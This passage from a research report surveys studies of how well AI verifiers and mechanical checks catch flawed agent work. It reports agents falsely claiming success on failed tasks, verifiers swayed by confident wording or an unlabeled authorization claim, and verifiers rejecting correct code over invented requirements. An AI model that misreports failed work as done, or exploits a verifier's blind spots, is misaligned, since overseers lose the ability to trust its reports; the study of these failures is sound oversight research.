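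The experiments above count a solution as good if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is faulty. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter standard. It collected 80 recent mathematics competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Three of the leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A step failed if it was wrong, lacked sufficient support or built on an earlier error.

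The researchers had 29 models grade the same steps. A verifier approved a solution only if it marked every step correct. The published rates imply that 42 solutions were correct throughout and 158 were flawed, so the base rate of flawed solutions was 79%. The table shows six of the verifiers, with residual risks calculated from those counts.

| Verifier | Correct solutions approved | Flawed solutions approved | Residual risk |
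|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 of 42 | 10 of 158 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 42 | 15 of 158 | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 of 42 | 32 of 158 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 42 | 65 of 158 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 of 42 | 126 of 158 | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 of 42 | 132 of 158 | 76% |

Llama-3.3-70B marked 90% of the wrong steps as correct, and its approval lowered the risk only from 79% to 76%. It scored 2.5 out of 100 at finding the first error in a solution, compared with 58 on an older test with easier problems. A verifier's results on easier problems can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on harder ones.

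Even GPT-5 was better at rejecting flawed solutions than at finding their errors. It rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, where rejecting any one step counted as rejecting the whole solution. When Pandit and colleagues asked it directly for the first wrong step, it answered correctly for only 63% of the flawed solutions. An agent that tries to fix its work from such feedback may change the wrong part.

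In Hard2Verify, the ranking of the verifiers roughly matched their ability to solve hard mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues found that capability hardly helps on hard problems, but the problems in their experiment were hard for every model they tested. Hard2Verify includes stronger models, some of which seem capable enough to check such work. The finding by Zhou and colleagues therefore probably reflects the limits of the models they tested, and is a poor reason to give up on better verifiers.

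Some of the missed errors were omissions. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and ignored one of them. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted both steps. The written parts of both solutions looked reasonable, much as the eight edits did in the receipt job.

The three generators also judged their own and one another's solutions. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own, so self-verification isn't always the worst arrangement.

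Pandit and colleagues also report that models graded their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, and take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that marked all of its own steps as correct would get the same score for grading as for solving. A higher grading score shows only that the model grades better than one that approves every step.

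### Getting more out of weak verifiers

If one verdict from a weak verifier is unreliable, a team can give the verifier more time, collect more verdicts or combine several verifiers.

Hard2Verify found that verifiers did better when they reasoned for longer. Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers with a kind of average that is low if a verifier does badly on either correct or incorrect steps. When the small open model gpt-oss-20B reasoned at length, its score rose from 60 to 71, and GPT-5's score rose by 12%. Taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B barely changed its score, as one would expect if the quick verdicts mostly share the same errors.

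Combining different verifiers can achieve much more. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) present a system called Weaver in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and scored every answer with 33 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some were ordinary language models acting as judges, and others were reward models, which other developers had trained to score answers.

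Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes, discards the worst verifiers and estimates how reliable the rest are from how often they agree. It then gives the more reliable ones more weight and picks the answer most likely to be right. On four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, its choice was right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for the generator's first answer and 72.2% for the most common of its 100 answers. The weights mattered a great deal, since an unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models reached only 69.1%.

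Running all the verifiers produces about 3,300 scores per question. Weaver also needs known answers for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many of the generator's answers are right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the computation by training a small model to imitate the combined scores, which kept about 98% of the accuracy. But the full set of verifiers must still be run first to produce the training data.

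Weaver's estimates also assume that the verifiers' errors are independent, given whether the answer is correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less than the one before, and attributed this to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

Choosing the best of 100 answers is also easier than deciding whether to approve one. Weaver always picks an answer, so it picked a wrong one for the 8.1% of questions where all 100 were wrong. For another 4.2%, it picked a wrong answer although a right one was available. To work as a verifier in this report's sense, Weaver would need a cutoff below which it approves nothing, and these results don't show how well such a cutoff would work.

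### From short answers to agent work

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that carry out long tasks. A model judge usually outputs its most likely score, such as 5 out of 5. This method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Two runs that would both get a 5 can therefore have slightly different scores.

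In one task, the agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its results. The successful run compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. The failed run created a new database instead of making this comparison. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed the difference but described it as minor. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, the two runs tied in 88 of 100 evaluations. With averaged scores on a 20-point scale, the successful run scored higher in 77 evaluations and the failed run in 23.

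Kwok and colleagues then measured how often the verifier ranked a successful run above a failed run of the same task, where guessing would be right half the time. Finer scores raised this from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using sixteen evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Splitting the question into three (whether the run met the requirements, whether the output was as expected and whether the logs showed errors) gave 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single question.

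These improvements led to modest gains on whole tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single runs and 86.5% of the time when the verifier chose among five runs. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a bit more than a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the verifier chose among runs by three models and reached 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone.

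Encouragingly, even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and older model, could improve on the work of GPT-5.5. But each comparison takes 24 evaluations in the standard setup, and the method again ranks runs without approving any, so one of the five runs ranks first even if all of them fail. When Sun and colleagues applied a version of the method to 180 successful and failed runs, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, which leaves no obvious threshold for approval.

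The agent studies change how the verifier scores or what it can inspect, whereas the experiments with short answers, by Zhou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, paired many generators with many verifiers. Newer models have long overtaken most of the models in those pairings, so the error rates from 2025 aren't reliable estimates for a current system.

The explanations for these rates are more likely than the rates themselves to apply to long tasks, though some more than others. Coherent mistakes should be at least as hard to catch, because the verifier has more to read and mistakes are easier to miss in a long, well-written report. The verifier's habit of re-solving the problem may matter less, because redoing hours of work is rarely practical. The verifier may instead rely more on whether the work looks right, which would favor strong generators even further. These are inferences, and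 Lu and colleagues leave tasks with many rounds of work and feedback to future research.

Short problems also leave out a difficulty from the receipt job, where the transcript might not show the actual state of the files. Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters by having gpt-5.6-luna choose among five runs of each Terminal-Bench task in two ways. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed runs, it picked a successful run 24 times when it scored the transcripts and 30 times when it could run checks on the files and programs each agent had left behind.

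The comparison somewhat favors the checks, because their verdicts can leave several runs tied for first and Sun and colleagues counted a task as a success if any tied run had succeeded. A different model scoring transcripts also reached about 28 of the 36. Still, the result suggests that a team can improve its verifier by letting it inspect the work directly, without using a more capable model.

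## Tests of verifiers on false, unsupported and half-finished work

Experiments with short problems measure how often verifiers approve wrong answers. Researchers have studied why verifiers approve an agent's failed work by collecting finished runs whose outcomes they could determine independently, from a database or from people who read the whole record.

### Failed work with a confident report

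Advani studied false success, in which an agent reports failed work as done, using two public collections of runs. The larger collection has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents were built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program compared the final state of each run with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed.

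That comparison doesn't show what the agent told the customer, so Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" and "has been" counted as claims of completion, and those such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. A failed run with a claim and no admission was a false success. The search found 616 false successes (36% of the failures) and 753 honest failures, and left 361 runs unclassified. Human labels agreed with the search on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

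False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning, but it tended to use it to argue that an action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani then used five models as verifiers on about 300 of the runs. Each model reported whether the agent had completed the task and its confidence in that verdict. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

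| What the verifier received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| The run without its closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| The run and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| The run without any of the agent's prose | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
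| The run, with instructions to go turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| The run and the full task specification | 0.632 | 0.529 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

No combination exceeded 0.65. The comparison involves only about 200 runs, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

The last row is the most surprising, because the specification listed the actions the agent should have taken. Advani compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.632 in that row with its best score, 0.640, and concludes that the verifiers had enough information but failed to use it. The first row is a fairer comparison, since both prompts include the whole run, and it suggests that the specification helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o a little. But a verifier that has both the expected actions and the agent's actual commands should be able to compare them, and these verifiers mostly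 couldn't.

The scores leave out honest failures, which are easier to catch, and so cover only the hardest ones. A verifier would probably do better on an ordinary mix of failures.

### What verifiers take for completion

Honest failures and false successes both failed, so the right verdict is the same for both. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed than the false successes, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap remained after Advani removed the explicit admissions of failure.

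A verifier should respond to an admission of failure, which is good evidence that the run failed, but it should not treat a confident closing message as good evidence of success, because failed runs can end with the same words.

Advani also tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving everything else in the runs the same. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as verifiers, the new wording alone changed each model's verdict on 11 of 45 runs, or about a quarter.

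If confident prose misleads verifiers, one remedy is to remove it, as Anthropic does in auto mode. In Advani's test, removing the agent's prose improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 0.576 to 0.605 and made Llama 3.3 70B worse. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) suggests that the remedy is only partial because the agent still chose which commands to run. The evidence a verifier needs may be in files or databases that those commands never displayed, as when the receipt agent searches only one folder.

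The second collection, AppWorld, has agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't need to search for phrases. The study used 1,879 failed runs by two kinds of agent that sometimes reported failure. The agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 of them (76%).

The verifiers for AppWorld saw only the agent's commands and, in some cases, the task. The best AUROC was 0.54. Advani attributes this to verifiers taking a long and varied series of commands as a sign that the task was complete, even when the commands only looked things up.

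This is weaker evidence than the results from tau2-bench. The test set had 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, but no successful runs. A perfect verifier would have rejected all 200 with equal confidence and scored 0.5. The score of 0.54 therefore doesn't measure how readily these verifiers approve bad work, although long series of commands may still mislead them.

Screenshots can also mislead verifiers. *OpenComputer* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells. The difference is tiny on the screen, but a program that reads the spreadsheet itself can detect it.

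### A simple detector and its limits

Advani compared the verifiers with a much cruder method, a small statistical model that counted words and word pairs in each run and learned from labeled examples which were typical of false successes. On tau2-bench tasks not in its training data, the model reached an AUROC of about 0.83. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a verifier.

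A company might use such a score to choose the most suspicious runs for human review. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best verifier.

Much of this gap comes from the different shares of false successes in the test sets. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test and about 45% in the verifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect verifier that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. Flagging runs at random would catch 10%, so the verifier's 13% is still poor. AUROC is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix of runs, and the detector scores clearly higher on it too, at about 0.83 against the verifier's 0.64.

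Unlike the verifiers, the detector had a large set of past runs with known outcomes, so it could learn how failed refunds usually look in these simulations. The verifiers had to rely on general impressions of what successful work looks like.

The detector may also have benefited from how Advani defined the labels. A run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained certain phrases, while a successful run could end in any way, so the detector could do well partly by recognizing those phrases. Advani checked for this by hiding the thirty most useful words and phrases, which barely changed the result, and by training on everything except the closing message, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.934 to 0.924. These scores are well above 0.83, so the checks probably used runs of the same tasks for training and testing. If so, the detector may partly have recognized tasks that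 agents often fail.

Even with favorable labels, half of the runs the detector flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. It also transferred poorly between domains. Versions trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, averaged less than 0.70. A simple version recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 examples of each kind from the new domain. A company would first need to establish the true outcome of some of its own runs, and even then the detector would only help it choose which runs to inspect.

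The ceiling of 0.65 may also not apply to current models, because the newest verifier tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

### Partial evidence and invented demands

Newer verifiers do much better when the question is narrow and they are given the evidence. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of 2,458 items. Each item pairs a model's work with one requirement, and the verifier decides whether the work meets it. The work is a long research report in 1,615 items and a record of a coding agent in the other 843. Two groups of people independently labeled every item. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers rechecked the rest.

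Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best on coding, with 89.4%. The best models were about as accurate as the two groups of human labelers, who averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% on research reports, which is barely better than guessing.

These scores are far better than those in Advani's test, but the task was easier because Peng and colleagues removed any requirement that a reader couldn't settle from the material provided. Under that rule, the receipt job could include the requirement "the agent ran the existing tests", because the record shows it, but could include "the agent updated every call" only if the record contained a complete search.

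Peng and colleagues read the leading models' remaining errors and found two main kinds. In the first, the verifier treated evidence that the work met part of a requirement as proof that it met all of it, which leads to false acceptance. In the second, the verifier rejected good work for not meeting a demand that the requirement didn't contain, such as a particular wording.

A condensed example in the paper shows how a verifier can approve a response based on a related fact that doesn't meet the requirement. A coding assistant had instructions to keep secret keys private and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. This violated the requirement being checked, which was that the assistant should not reveal its hidden instructions. The verifier approved the response because the assistant had refused to reveal the key.

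Verifiers of phone agents make similar mistakes. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs of agents operating Android apps and had two to four people label each run. They tested several published methods of presenting a run to a verifier, each with several models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Simply showing the verifier a sample of screenshots worked about as well as the more elaborate methods, or better.

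An error analysis covered the runs that a model misjudged under at least four of five methods. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78 such runs, and 71 of them were false acceptances. It accepted incomplete work in 27 of these, overlooked a condition in another 27 (for example, that the user wanted the *nearest* parking lot), and accepted a screen that merely looked right in the other 17. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, but most of them, 30, were false rejections. Its most common mistake was to focus on the last screenshot and miss that the agent had completed the task earlier.

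Incomplete work was a major source of false acceptances in both studies, consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding on planted omissions.

Asking about each requirement separately can keep a verifier from overlooking one. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements about a coding record into a single request, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten percentage points. Combining requirements had little effect on accuracy for research reports, which were about a seventh as long. Repeating a request and taking the majority verdict helped somewhat, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

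### How independent the mistakes are

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 scored similarly on RuVerBench but often erred on different items. The average overlap between their errors was 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. Peng and colleagues call this overlap surprisingly low and conclude that the errors depend more on the model than on how hard the requirement is.

This is encouraging for a team wanting a second opinion from another developer's model, but it doesn't mean the errors are independent. Accurate verifiers make few errors, so their errors would seldom coincide by chance. If overlap means the errors two verifiers share divided by all the errors either one makes, two independent verifiers about as accurate as these would have an overlap of roughly 4% on research reports and 7% on coding. The measured overlap is about three to four times as high.

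By the same calculation, when one of these models is wrong about a coding requirement, another is also wrong about 34% of the time, compared with about 13% overall. A second verifier would therefore correct many of the first one's errors, but far fewer than its overall accuracy suggests.

These figures correspond to an error correlation of slightly over 0.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found almost the same average correlation, 0.21, between pairs of judges in a group of ten models. With that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The dependence between errors was stronger among the most accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies.

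The panel of nine judges that Han cites had an even higher average correlation, 0.39. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once.

A low overlap between two verifiers' errors can also hide the errors that matter most for approval, which are the pieces of bad work that both accept. A strict verifier errs mainly by rejecting good work and a permissive one by accepting bad work, so they can share few errors overall. The permissive verifier may still accept every piece of bad work that gets past the strict one.

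Something similar happened in the test of phone agents. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B shared only 22 persistent errors, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the runs themselves were ambiguous. But 17 of the 22 were false acceptances, and GPT-5-mini had only 18 persistent false acceptances in total. Adding Qwen2.5-VL-72B as a second verifier would have done little to stop 17 of those 18.

On RuVerBench, the leading models also differed in how strict they were with each kind of work. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding, where it often treated optional steps as required, but more lenient about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was more lenient about coding and strict about facts and formatting in research reports. These differences probably explain part of the low overlap. A team choosing a second verifier should therefore collect bad work that the first one approved and measure how much of it the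 second one rejects.

### A claim that loses its "unverified" label

Verifiers often receive a summary instead of the full record. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested what happens when a summary keeps a claim but drops the note that nobody has verified it.

Hu wrote 16 harmless requests and 40 risky ones that would be acceptable only with proper authorization, such as giving a contractor access to a company's analytics. The verifier had to approve or refuse each request. In one version, it also read a note that began with "(UNVERIFIED)" and said that another agent had asserted the action was authorized. In another, the note said only "this action is authorized". The table shows how often five of the eleven models approved the risky requests.

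| Verifier | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no label | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The first four models approved far more often when the label was removed. They treated an unlabeled claim much like a verified one, although nothing in the note supported it. Qwen2.5-3B did even worse, approving nearly every risky request when anyone claimed authorization, even with the warning attached.

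Removing the label also removed the words that attributed the claim to another agent, so the experiment changed two things at once. A further test suggests that the explicit warning matters more than the attribution. With "requester-reported" in place of "UNVERIFIED", Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky requests instead of 16%.

Hu then checked whether ordinary software loses the label without any attack. When models summarized a conversation containing the label, 10% to 13% of the summaries presented the authorization as fact. When models shortened notes for an agent's long-term memory, the rate was 36% to 90%. After both steps in sequence, three verifiers approved 57% to 81% of the risky requests, up from 0% to 5% with the label in place.

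The "unverified" label did not make these verifiers good at telling risky requests from safe ones. They also rejected 47% to 100% of the harmless requests with the label, and none without it. They seem to have become cautious about requests in general when they saw the word "unverified", and to have generally trusted requests when they didn't.

A better summarizer preserved some wording about verification in 98% of cases, but two verifiers still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorization first and mention at the end that verification was unavailable, so the warning was no longer clearly attached to the claim.

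Telling the verifier to accept only verified authorization worked for Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama-3.1-8B then refused nearly every harmless request, even when the authorization was marked as verified. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field that stays attached to the claim, though the study doesn't test such a system.

Most of these models are small. Stronger ones may handle the missing label better, but they can't recover information that a summary has dropped. Separately, a model can misread what a user agreed to even when the full conversation is available.

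### Prompts that trade one error for another

Many developers ask verifiers to explain their verdicts, hoping this will make the verifiers more careful. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this idea on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. Five models judged whether each solution met the written requirement, without running the code. One prompt asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third and longest asked for a corrected program as well.

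The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks. The first figure in each cell is the false acceptance rate and the second is the false rejection rate.

| Verifier | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
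| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |

Every model was stricter with the longest prompt than with the shortest. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o approved no faulty programs, but it rejected nearly three quarters of the correct ones. At a base rate of 20%, the shortest prompt would already have kept GPT-4o's residual risk below 1%. Removing the remaining risk would have meant rejecting almost half of all correct programs in addition to those it already rejected with the shortest prompt.

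Asking only for an explanation had less predictable effects. It made GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B much stricter, but Mistral Small 3.1 accepted twice as many faulty programs as before.

Llama 3.1 8B did especially badly on QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms. With the longest prompt, it approved 12 of the 40 faulty programs and only 9 of the 40 correct ones. The sample is small, but the model's approval was no evidence that a program worked.

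Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic that didn't exist. In 14%, it invented a requirement, the same kind of error Peng and colleagues found. Asking a model to explain what is wrong and then fix it may encourage these errors, because the request implies that something is wrong.

The explanations didn't always match the verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the two, and it found 61 contradictions in its own reviews and 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict rejected a program that the explanation supported, whereas in 88% of Gemini's, the verdict approved a program even though the explanation described a defect. A system that reads only the verdict would accept the programs Gemini wrongly approved in this way.

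Peng and colleagues also found no single prompt that suited every model. When they told verifiers to approve only if the work met a requirement explicitly and completely, Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. They used a fifth of the test for these comparisons, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but a team can't assume that a stricter instruction will improve its verifier.

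An explanation is more useful when someone can test it. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overturned a rejection if the original passed the tests and the fix made no meaningful difference. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP, the largest set of tasks, fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while its false acceptance rate rose only from 0% to 0.4%. These results are better than a reviewer might get on new code, because the procedure used the benchmark's own tests, and the reviewer may not have equivalent ones.

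A verifier can also produce a test as evidence for its verdict. Sun and colleagues describe a run that received a full score from a benchmark's official checks although it violated a condition stated in the task. Their verifier rejected the run and saved a counterexample that anyone could run. The case also shows that the ground truth in these studies can be wrong.

### Whether verifiers lean towards approval

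The verifiers in Jin and Chen's study mostly rejected too much, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted too much. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers that supply the reward in language model training. They conclude that verifiers based on language models lean towards accepting, whereas rules that compare an answer with an answer key lean towards rejecting.

Their main figures for this lean toward acceptance, 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections, come from the experiment described earlier with 500 answers to mathematics problems. Both are percentages of all 500 answers. The false acceptance rate as defined here, a share of the wrong answers only, was at least 40%, and the false rejection rate, a share of the correct answers only, was at least 24%. Either rate could have been the larger one, depending on how many answers were wrong, so this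 experiment alone is weak evidence for a lean.

Other results in the review support the conclusion better. One study compared a weak verifier with a panel of frontier models. The weak verifier wrongly accepted 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8% on medical requirements, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. Some verifiers also approve text that has no content.

Some verifiers, however, err mainly by rejecting correct work. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid graph coloring. Gupta and Joshi say that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Consistent with this, verifiers in the other studies tended to accept too much when they judged a run by how finished it looked, and to reject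 too much when a prompt asked them to find and fix faults.

Whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects work matters even when its overall accuracy is the same, especially if an agent learns from the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make it collapse.

Wang and colleagues compared two such verifiers by using each to train a phone agent. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each judged 88.8% of runs correctly, but 94% of the runs that GPT-5.2 approved had succeeded, compared with 80% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On the easier tasks, the agent trained with GPT-5.2 peaked at a 42.6% success rate, and the other peaked at 39.9%. On the full set of tasks, the two agents were level by the end of training, so Wang and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive.

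## Audits of mechanical checks: what fixed rules catch and miss

A mechanical check, such as a test or a database query, is not affected by confident wording, which can mislead a language model. It applies the same rule to every submission, so anyone who studies the rule can predict its mistakes, which occur where the rule differs from what the requester wanted.

### Six kinds of check

The table lists six common checks, starting with those that establish the least. Each check always catches the fault in the second column if its rule is correct and it runs on the delivered work.

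| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A file exists, or a command exited cleanly | The agent never created the file | The file has the wrong contents |
| The format is valid | A required field is missing | A field holds a false value |
| A cited source exists | The web address leads nowhere | The page does not support the claim |
| The tests pass | A tested function gives a wrong result | An untested function gives a wrong result |
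| The database holds the expected record | The agent never entered the refund | The customer was not entitled to the refund |
| A proof is valid | A step does not follow from earlier ones | The theorem is not the one people meant |

A clean exit is especially weak evidence, because a command can finish without errors and still not do what its user intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is a checklist for people who have written a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One item on the list is whether the project's main file imports the file that contains the proof. Without that import, the usual build command can finish without errors even though it never checked the proof.

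A valid format is weak evidence that an output is correct. In an experiment in *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a small model turned written requests into lists of requirements. Automatic checks removed 10 of 149 entries because a formula was invalid or a quotation didn't match the request. In 54 of the 139 entries that passed, the model had turned an optional preference into a requirement.

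The gap is also large for citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links to their sources. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 48% of its cited claims had support. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, though more than 92% of its links still worked.

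Another model judged whether each source supported its claim and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the exact percentages depend on that model. The link check also wrongly rejects genuine sources behind paywalls.

Tests catch more problems, but only if the system acts on the results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares coding agents' own test runs with the results of a later grader. In at least 43 of 300 failures, a test that failed in the later grading had already failed in the agent's own output, and the output still reported it as failing the last time it appeared. A rule that blocks approval while any test fails would have caught those cases, but it would also block good work in projects where some tests were failing before the agent started.

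A database record is strong evidence only if the agent can't write it. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a credit agent that must not set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true unless the customer has explicitly consented. A query can read this field instantly, but because the agent fills it in, the query establishes only that the agent recorded consent.

### The checks applied to the receipt job

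The receipt job would pass most of these checks. The edited files exist, the test command exited cleanly, the code is well formed and the existing tests pass. The check on sources doesn't apply because the agent cited none.

A database query for orders without receipts could expose a neglected call, but only after someone had placed an order through that call.

The closest thing to a proof is a static checker, which analyzes a program without running it. It can report every direct call that omits a required value, so it would list all four neglected calls before any customer hit the error. It would miss a call that the program constructs while running. It also couldn't detect whether a call passes the right language, so it would accept one that always passes "English".

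The static checker succeeds where the tests fail because its rule covers every direct call. It needs no understanding of shops or receipts.

### Rules that are wrong

Even a simple rule can misjudge what it was written to check. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four programs that check answers to mathematics problems against the known answers. Developers use such programs to score models and reward them during training.

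Xin tested checking programs on 4,990 known answers, using 43 kinds of change to the text. Some changes, such as adding a period at the end, could not change an answer's meaning, so rejecting the rewritten answer was a mistake. Others, such as adding one to a number, made the answer wrong, and any program that accepted it had made an error. Nobody had to judge individual cases. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts, and Xin scored each program only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle.

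The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. A widely used library with one setting changed from its default had the highest rejection rate in any category, rejecting 50.0% of answers that differed only in spacing or punctuation. With the default setting, it still rejected 37.2% of those answers. The two settings disagreed on about half of all equivalent answers, so a model's published score can depend heavily on a setting that few papers report.

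One of the other programs accepted 16.0% of answers that were off by one. It ignores differences of up to 0.01%, which is 1 in 10,000, so it accepted all of these wrong answers when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. The 16.0% is therefore the share of correct answers in the test that were at least 10,000, and the rate a team sees in its own work would depend on how many of its answers are that large.

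The same program returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, mostly because it couldn't parse the notation, but it was right about all the rest. Its accuracy on equivalent answers looks flawless if a team excludes the cases without a verdict, and mediocre if the team counts them as errors. Xin recommends separately reporting how often a checker returns a verdict.

The audit shows that mechanical errors are easy to find and often easy to fix. Its rates don't predict how often the same problems will occur with real answers, because the audit used stray periods and off-by-one answers more often than models produce them.

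Tests for code also accept wrong work. Xin cites an audit in which the tests for 28.5% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified accepted a change known to be incorrect.

### Passing the tests without building the library

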